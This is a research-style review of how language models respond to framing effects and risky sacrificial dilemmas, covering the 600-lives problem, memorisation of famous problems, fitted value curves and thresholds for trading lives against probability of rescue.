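Without cards, four of the six models had a larger gap than the 50 points in the original human experiment, although the models' figures combine lives with money, equipment and forest. With cards, five of the six models had a larger gap for lives than their average for the other stories. GPT-4.1 always took the safe option when the outbreak prompt described it as people saved, but only 73% of the time when the prompt described it as 400 certain deaths.

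The gap between the two wordings may have narrowed partly because the cards pushed models towards the safe option. Most details on the cards count against the gamble, and models nearly always opened the worst-case card when they could open three or four. According to that card, the outbreak gamble will probably save nobody. The extra step in the prompts with cards could also have changed the answers. More information did not always reduce sensitivity to wording. For GPT-4o mini, the gap across all stories fell to 36 points with two cards, then rose to 66 with four.

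The study also included 198 students, but they saw each story in only one wording. The outbreak and the fund always came first, described as gains, and the storm and the wildfire followed, described as losses. The study therefore has no human figure for the outbreak described by deaths. When students opened at most one card before deciding, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the first two stories and 49% in the last two. That difference could come from the wording, the topics or the order.

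It also can't settle whether models read the numbers as minimums, because one paraphrase says "exactly 200 people will be saved" but none describes exactly 400 deaths. The original outbreak wordings also differ in what they leave out, since the first doesn't mention what happens to the other 400 people.

### When loss wording makes a model more cautious

Loss wording can have the opposite effect when it describes only the risky action. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions in healthcare, finance, careers and law. A prompt might describe the same action as having an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding. The advice changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of the comparisons.

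Only 0.63% of the comparisons switched directly between "yes" and "no". In 92% of the changes, the advice was less favourable to the action under loss wording, moving from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no". This fits the 600-lives result because loss wording makes a different option sound bad in each case. It presents the safe option in the 600-lives problem as 400 certain deaths, whereas in these prompts it draws attention to the chance that the risky action will fail.

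In a follow-up with three of the models, rewriting the probabilities in a standard form cut the rate of changes from 34.2% to 6.7%. None of these prompts asked a model to choose between numbers of lives, so the result doesn't show that the same method would work for the outbreak.

### Recognising a famous problem

GPT-4.1 may have treated the outbreak differently because people die in it, or because it recognised one of the best-known problems in psychology. A model that recognises the problem might repeat the typical human answers, or it might recall that the two versions are equivalent and answer them consistently.

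Some newer models may also answer more like people because of memorization. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put published psychology questions to four families of models. In one pair, the first question gives the chooser $1,000 and then offers another $500 for certain or an even chance of another $1,000. The second gives $2,000 and then offers a sure loss of $500 or an even chance of losing $1,000. Both lead to $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Across six such questions about preferences, Claude 3 Opus gave four human-like answers and the older Claude 2 gave one. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback is partly responsible, but a larger model may also have memorized more of the published answers.

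Resistance to framing on a famous problem may also fail to carry over to a new one. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. On the original framing problem, Jev chose the sure option every time under gain wording and 97% of the time under loss wording, but the probability it gave the gamble was 34 points higher under loss wording. In an edited version, it always chose the sure option, and loss wording lowered the probability it gave the gamble by 11 points. Recording only the chosen option would have hidden both shifts.

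The same study shows more clearly why results on famous problems can mislead. In one such problem, people often judge that someone is more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than to have the job at all, which is impossible. Jev answered the original correctly 500 times out of 500 and an edited version incorrectly all 500 times. This doesn't prove that Jev had memorised the original, but its correct answers were clearly weak evidence that it could apply the underlying rule.

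Changing the numbers is one way to control for a model's familiarity with the original problem. Suppose 450 ferry passengers are in danger, and a rescue service can either save 180 for certain or take a 40% chance of saving all 450. The 1992 parameters still predict a reversal, with ratios of 0.83 for lives saved and 0.81 for deaths. If a model's wording gap disappeared with these numbers, familiarity would be a likely explanation for the original gap. It would be best to change the story in a separate, later test, because a new story can add reasons to gamble, as the championship game did.

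A more demanding control uses numbers for which prospect theory predicts no reversal. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* notes that framing effects change when probabilities are low. In one such case, 600 people are at risk, the sure option saves 6, and the gamble has a 1% chance of saving everyone. Under prospect theory's 1992 parameters, the gamble is worth 3.2 times as much as the sure option when the prompt gives the number saved, and is 0.95 times as bad when it gives the number of deaths. A chooser with those parameters therefore gambles in both cases. A model that has only learned to choose the sure option for gains and the gamble for losses would still switch between them.

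### What a reversal means for a fitted curve

A framing effect rules out any single value function over the final number of survivors. Let u(s) be the value of an outcome with s survivors. Preferring the sure option in the first wording means that u(200) is greater than the value of a gamble between u(600) and u(0), while preferring the gamble in the second wording means that u(200) is smaller. No function u can satisfy both conditions, even if the probabilities are weighted, as long as each outcome keeps the same weight in both wordings.

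A curve can produce different choices in the two wordings if it starts from a different reference point in each. If value is the square root of the number of people and probabilities are undistorted, saving 200 people is worth 14.1 and the gamble is worth 8.2. When deaths are counted instead, the sure option has a badness of 20 and the gamble 16.3. The same exponent therefore makes a chooser risk-averse about survivors and risk-seeking about deaths.

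Combining answers to the two wordings before fitting a curve would hide this. The average of 72% and 22% is 47%, which would make Tversky and Kahneman's participants look almost indifferent to risk, although neither group was. An experimenter should fit a separate curve to each wording and check whether the two predict the same choices. The prompts behind the logarithmic curves in *Utility Engineering* described people saved from illness, so those curves may not hold for prompts that count deaths.

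The absence of a framing effect is weaker evidence about the shape of a model's value curve than the presence of one. Wording should not affect a model that values lives in proportion to their number and takes probabilities at face value, or one that always converts deaths into survivors and then takes the square root of their number. The second model would choose the 200 sure survivors under both descriptions, and this consistency would not show that it values each additional life less than the last.

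## Combining chance and number when saving some means harming others

In the 600-lives problem, neither programme harms anyone who would otherwise have been safe. Suppose instead that a flood will drown all n people in a village if a planner does nothing. Opening a floodgate would save them with probability p, but it would also send the water across a farm and kill a farmer who is otherwise safe. This is a risky sacrificial dilemma, in which harming one person gives the others only a chance of rescue.

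Refusing to open the gate is harder to interpret than refusing to gamble in an ordinary rescue. The chooser may care little about the fiftieth villager, put little trust in a 20% chance, or refuse to kill anyone no matter how many people that would save.

### Four rules for choosing a gate

Suppose the planner has already decided to open one of two gates, and opening either one would kill one farmer. The north gate has a 90% chance of saving a hamlet of 10 people, and the south gate has a 20% chance of saving a village of 50. The table shows what the planner should do under each of four simple rules.

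| Rule | Hamlet (10 people, 90%) | Village (50 people, 20%) | Choice | Village's chance at which the choice switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved, p × n | 9 | 10 | village | 18% |
| Number alone, n | 10 | 50 | village | none, always the village |
| Probability alone, p | 0.9 | 0.2 | hamlet | 90% |
| Square root, p × √n | 2.8 | 1.4 | hamlet | 40% |

A single choice can't show which rule the model follows, because each gate fits two of the rules. But the experimenter can vary the village's chance of survival and note where the model switches gates, as the last column shows.

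All four rules have the form p^g × n^α, where p is the probability of success and n is the number of lives saved. Expected lives saved has α = g = 1, number alone has g = 0, probability alone has α = 0, and the square-root rule has α = 0.5 and g = 1. The choice switches at a probability of 0.9 × 5^(−α/g), which depends only on the ratio of α to g. As with ordinary gambles, the switch point therefore can't distinguish valuing lives nonlinearly from distorting probabilities.

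Either gate kills one farmer, so this choice also doesn't show whether the model finds the killing acceptable. Testing that requires having the model choose between opening a gate and leaving both shut.

### Multiplying or adding

Suppose a model rates how acceptable it is to open a gate for several values of p and n. The experimenter can fit the equation

rating = c + a × p + b × n + d × (p × n).

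The last term, called an interaction, shows whether the effect of extra people depends on the chance of saving them. If the model multiplies number by probability, d is positive. If it adds a bonus for each, d is zero. In this invented example, the adding rule is 20p + 0.2n, and the prohibition is a rule against killing that gives every gate the lowest rating:

| People and chance of rescue | Multiplying | Adding | Fixed prohibition |
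|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people, 20% | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 50 people, 20% | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| 10 people, 90% | 9 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 people, 90% | 45 | 28 | 0 |

If a model multiplies the chance by the number of people, 40 more people are worth 8 points at a 20% chance and 36 points at a 90% chance, whereas if it adds the two, they are worth 8 points at either chance.

The test can fail if the ratings are compressed. The logarithm of p × n is ln p + ln n, so a model that multiplies would look like one that adds if its rating were the logarithm of the product. In that case, 40 more people would raise the rating by 1.6 at either probability. A rating scale with a maximum can also hide an interaction.

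Including gates that have no chance of working avoids this problem. If a chooser multiplies chance by number, a useless gate is worth zero whether 10 or 50 people are in danger, and compressing the scale cannot make those equal values differ. A chooser who adds the two would still prefer the useless gate for 50 people. Both gates may be rated at the bottom of the scale, which would hide that preference, so it is better to ask which of the two is worse to open and to allow the answer "equally bad".

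A fixed prohibition makes a, b and d all zero, but so does ignoring the numbers. A model that always opens the gate also has a flat curve, but at the top of the scale.

An experimenter can tell these apart by keeping the outcomes and removing the killing. Suppose the floodwater already threatens both the farmer and the village, and a single rescue team can either save the farmer for certain or try to save the n villagers with probability p. As before, the farmer dies if the planner chooses the village, but the planner no longer kills anyone. A model that responds to p and n here, but never opens the floodgate in the original version, is probably following a rule against killing. If its answers don't depend on p or n in either version, they can be explained without such a rule.

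### How people combine risk and harm

Shenhav and Greene recorded the brain activity of 34 people as they judged such cases, using moral dilemmas that varied both the number of lives and the odds (Harvard Gazette, 2010). Greene explained that separate brain structures track how likely an outcome is, track how large it is, and combine the two into a decision. The researchers concluded that at least some moral judgments depend on general mechanisms that people also use to decide about money and food, rather than on a special moral faculty.

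This makes it plausible that people combine chance and number when lives are at stake, but it doesn't show which formula they use. Across the four cases in the table above, for example, p × n and p × √n have a correlation of 0.96. Brain activity that rises with expected lives saved (p × n) would therefore also rise with p × √n, unless the experimenter chose cases that separate the two.

Later brain-imaging work suggests that people assess the harm separately from the number of lives. According to *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, comparing numbers of lives may rely on brain regions that respond about as strongly to sums of money. Assessing the harm to the person who may die seems to involve other regions, which earlier studies link to empathy and an aversion to harming people.

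People also apply different rules to the harm and the benefit in these dilemmas. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, gave each of 1,019 people one of eight scenarios. In half of the scenarios, a plan saves two people for certain but raises the risk of death for four bystanders by 25 percentage points. In the other half, the plan kills one bystander for certain but lowers the risk of death for eight people by 25 points. In expectation, every plan saves two lives and causes one death.

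The table gives the average answers, from −5 (very confident the plan is wrong) to 5 (very confident it is right).

| Where the 25-point change falls | Risk rises for four bystanders | Risk falls for eight people in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0% and 25% | 1.55 | 0.35 |
| Between 25% and 50% | 1.19 | 0.33 |
| Between 50% and 75% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Between 75% and 100% | −0.55 | 0.81 |

A chooser who maximises expected lives saved would answer the same way for every plan. People came close to this for benefits, where the differences are small enough to be due to chance. But they were much less willing to raise the bystanders' risk from 75% to 100% than from 0% to 25%. The usual probability weights don't explain this, because they also make the step from 0% to 25% look large.

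The effect is probably not a careless mistake, because it did not appear in similar decisions about money and it grew when people compared the versions side by side. People may feel that a plan that leaves bystanders no chance of surviving is killing, while one that creates a 25% risk is taking a chance. A formula based only on the expected number of deaths would not describe their choices correctly. An experiment that varies only the chance of saving the village would not detect the effect, because the farmer always dies.

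### What language models have faced so far

A limited search, which did not cover triage or public health, found no experiment with language models that varies both chance and number in a sacrificial dilemma. The closest, *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, varied the number, using nine dilemmas and seven ratios of lives saved to lives sacrificed, from 1:10 to 10:1. The versions also differed in whether the harm was direct, whether it was a means or a side effect, and whether the decision-maker benefited.

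When the dilemmas were in text, most of the six models acted more often as the ratio of lives saved to lives lost rose, following an S-shaped curve. LLaMA-3.2-90B acted in about 10% of cases when acting would kill ten people to save one, and in about 60% when it would kill one to save ten. When the same model saw the dilemma as a picture, it acted in 30% to 35% of cases at every ratio. When a model first described the picture and then decided from the description, the results were close to those for text, so the extra detail in the scene probably did not cause the difference.

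A model whose rate of acting stays flat as the ratio of people saved to people killed changes may not have a rule against harming people. LLaVA-v1.6-34B acted in about 10% of cases in text, which would fit such a rule. With pictures, it acted in nearly 100% of cases at every ratio, even when this killed ten people to save one. No plausible moral rule depends on the format in this way, so LLaVA's caution in text is weak evidence of a commitment against killing.

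Other studies keep the number fixed and change the kind of harm. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven models chose to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, and one declined to choose. When stopping the trolley meant pushing a person off a footbridge, Gemini endorsed the push, six models rejected it, and one again declined to choose. The study recommends varying the chance of success in a separate dilemma about stealing a drug, but did not do so for the trolley.

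*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) found much the same with newer models. With reasoning off or at its lowest setting, all five models allowed diverting the trolley, but only Gemini 3 Flash allowed pushing a stranger to save five workers. Three of the five accepted the loop case. In the usual version of that case, the side track leads back to the main one, so the trolley stops only because it hits the person there. If only the number of lives mattered, the models would have treated these cases alike.

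Madur mainly asked whether reasoning changes a model's verdict. Across 100 scenarios, many of which had nothing to do with saving lives, turning reasoning on or up changed 1% of the verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. The average amount of reasoning ranged from 33 tokens (short pieces of text) for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen. Claude's verdicts may therefore have been stable only because it hardly reasoned, although Gemini used 532 tokens and its verdicts were just as stable.

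These results are compatible with *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, in which reasoning before deciding raised the share of extra lives saved. Madur did not vary p or n systematically, so a model could respond more strongly to both after reasoning and still give the same verdict in the standard five-against-one case.

Sauter and Schirmer added a clause about consequences to each scenario without changing the people or the available actions. In one scenario, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them, and the added clause is that this could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Across 45 scenarios about killing, such clauses made the 22 models about 10 percentage points more likely to break the rule, on average. Vivid descriptions of suffering raised that likelihood by about 5 points, and making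 the victims family or friends raised it by about 4.

In a case about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, some models went from never breaking a rule to always breaking it after reading about the consequences. This result doesn't show how easily a model would agree to kill.

The 10-point average isn't a response to number either, because the prompt doesn't specify how many hostages there are or how many deaths the killing "could" prevent. The clause was supposed to make existing consequences explicit, but it adds a benefit that the original prompt doesn't mention, which is preventing the gang's further crimes. A model that maximised expected lives saved might change its answer for that reason alone. A model might also take the clause as a hint about the answer the user wants.

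Put together, the designs leave the same gap:

| Study | Number of lives | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* | seven ratios, from 1:10 to 10:1 | not varied |
| Ding and colleagues, first two trolley puzzles | five against one or four | not varied |
| *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* | includes one against two or five | not varied |
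| *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, trolley cases | not varied | not varied |
| Madur | not varied systematically | not varied systematically |
| Sauter and Schirmer | the same in both versions | not varied |

### Is there a number that makes killing acceptable?

An absolute rule against intentional killing forbids pushing the stranger, no matter how many people are on the track. It may allow diverting the trolley, since on some views the death on the side track is a side effect and not an intentional killing. Bartels (2008) points out that neither a strict ban covering both actions nor a simple count of lives explains why people treat the two cases differently.

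Moderate deontologists take a middle position. They hold that killing one person to save five is wrong, but that the rule gives way when enough lives are at stake. Their view predicts a threshold. If T is the number of expected lives that can justify killing one person, the planner may open the gate when

p × n ≥ T.

With T = 1, this is almost the same as maximising expected lives saved, and as T grows without limit, it becomes an absolute ban. People can set T differently, and the same person may set it higher for pushing someone than for diverting a threat.

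A threshold also gives another way to find out how a model combines chance and number. Suppose a model opens the gate once 20 villagers are certain to survive. The number needed at lower probabilities depends on its rule:

| Chance of saving the village | Needed if the threshold is on p × n | Needed if it is on p × √n | Needed if it is on n alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 40 | 80 | 20 |
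| 20% | 100 | 500 | 20 |

The S-shaped curves average over many dilemmas, so their shape does not establish that the model has thresholds. LLaMA-3.2-90B could have a sharp threshold in every dilemma, for example two to one when the harm is a side effect and fifty to one when it is direct, and the average would still rise smoothly. It could also have no threshold and become a little more willing to cause harm with each extra life saved. Plotting each dilemma separately would help distinguish these possibilities.

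Even at ten to one, LLaMA refused to act in about 40% of the text cases. Those refusals are equally consistent with an absolute ban and with a threshold of 20 or 1,000. The same is true of the models that wouldn't push one stranger to save five. To tell a ban from a threshold, an experimenter would have to raise the number to 50, 5,000 and perhaps five million. An unfamiliar story would also help because, as Madur warns, the models have almost certainly read about the standard trolley cases in training.

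People seem to be divided at much lower ratios. Ryazanov and colleagues' participants gave an average answer of 0.67, just above the midpoint, when plans saved two expected lives for each one lost. Individual answers varied widely, which suggests that people have different thresholds rather than a shared one of about two.

Someone might instead put the limit on the risk to the victim, for example by forbidding any plan that leaves an innocent person with more than a 20% chance of dying. Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, argues that such a cut-off gives absurd results:

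| Plan | Five people's chance of survival | One person's risk of death | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost | Verdict under the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rises from 10% to 20% | rises from 0% to 19% | 0.5 | 0.19 | allowed |
| B | rises from 1% to 99% | rises from 19.9% to 20.01% | 4.9 | 0.0011 | forbidden |

Plan B does far more good and almost no harm, yet the cut-off forbids it because the final risk is slightly above the limit. This is a strong objection to limiting the final risk. Limiting the increase in risk instead would allow both plans, but a planner could get around that limit by splitting one large increase into several small ones. Using a ratio of expected lives saved to expected lives lost avoids both problems, and a moderate deontologist can still demand much more than one life saved for each life taken.

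However, people also care about whether death is certain, which the ratio leaves out. Ryazanov and colleagues' participants objected more when the same increase in risk left the bystanders certain to die, even though the ratio was always two to one. A language model trained on human writing could have learned the same reaction, but researchers can't detect it using only dilemmas in which the victim always dies.

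The two versions of the flood could measure T directly. At each of several probabilities, the experimenter raises the number of villagers until the model sends the rescue team to the village, then repeats the process with the floodgate until the model opens it. Suppose a model sends the team once p × n passes 1 but opens the gate only once p × n passes 20. That model responds to expected lives in both cases, but requires 20 times as many when saving them involves killing.
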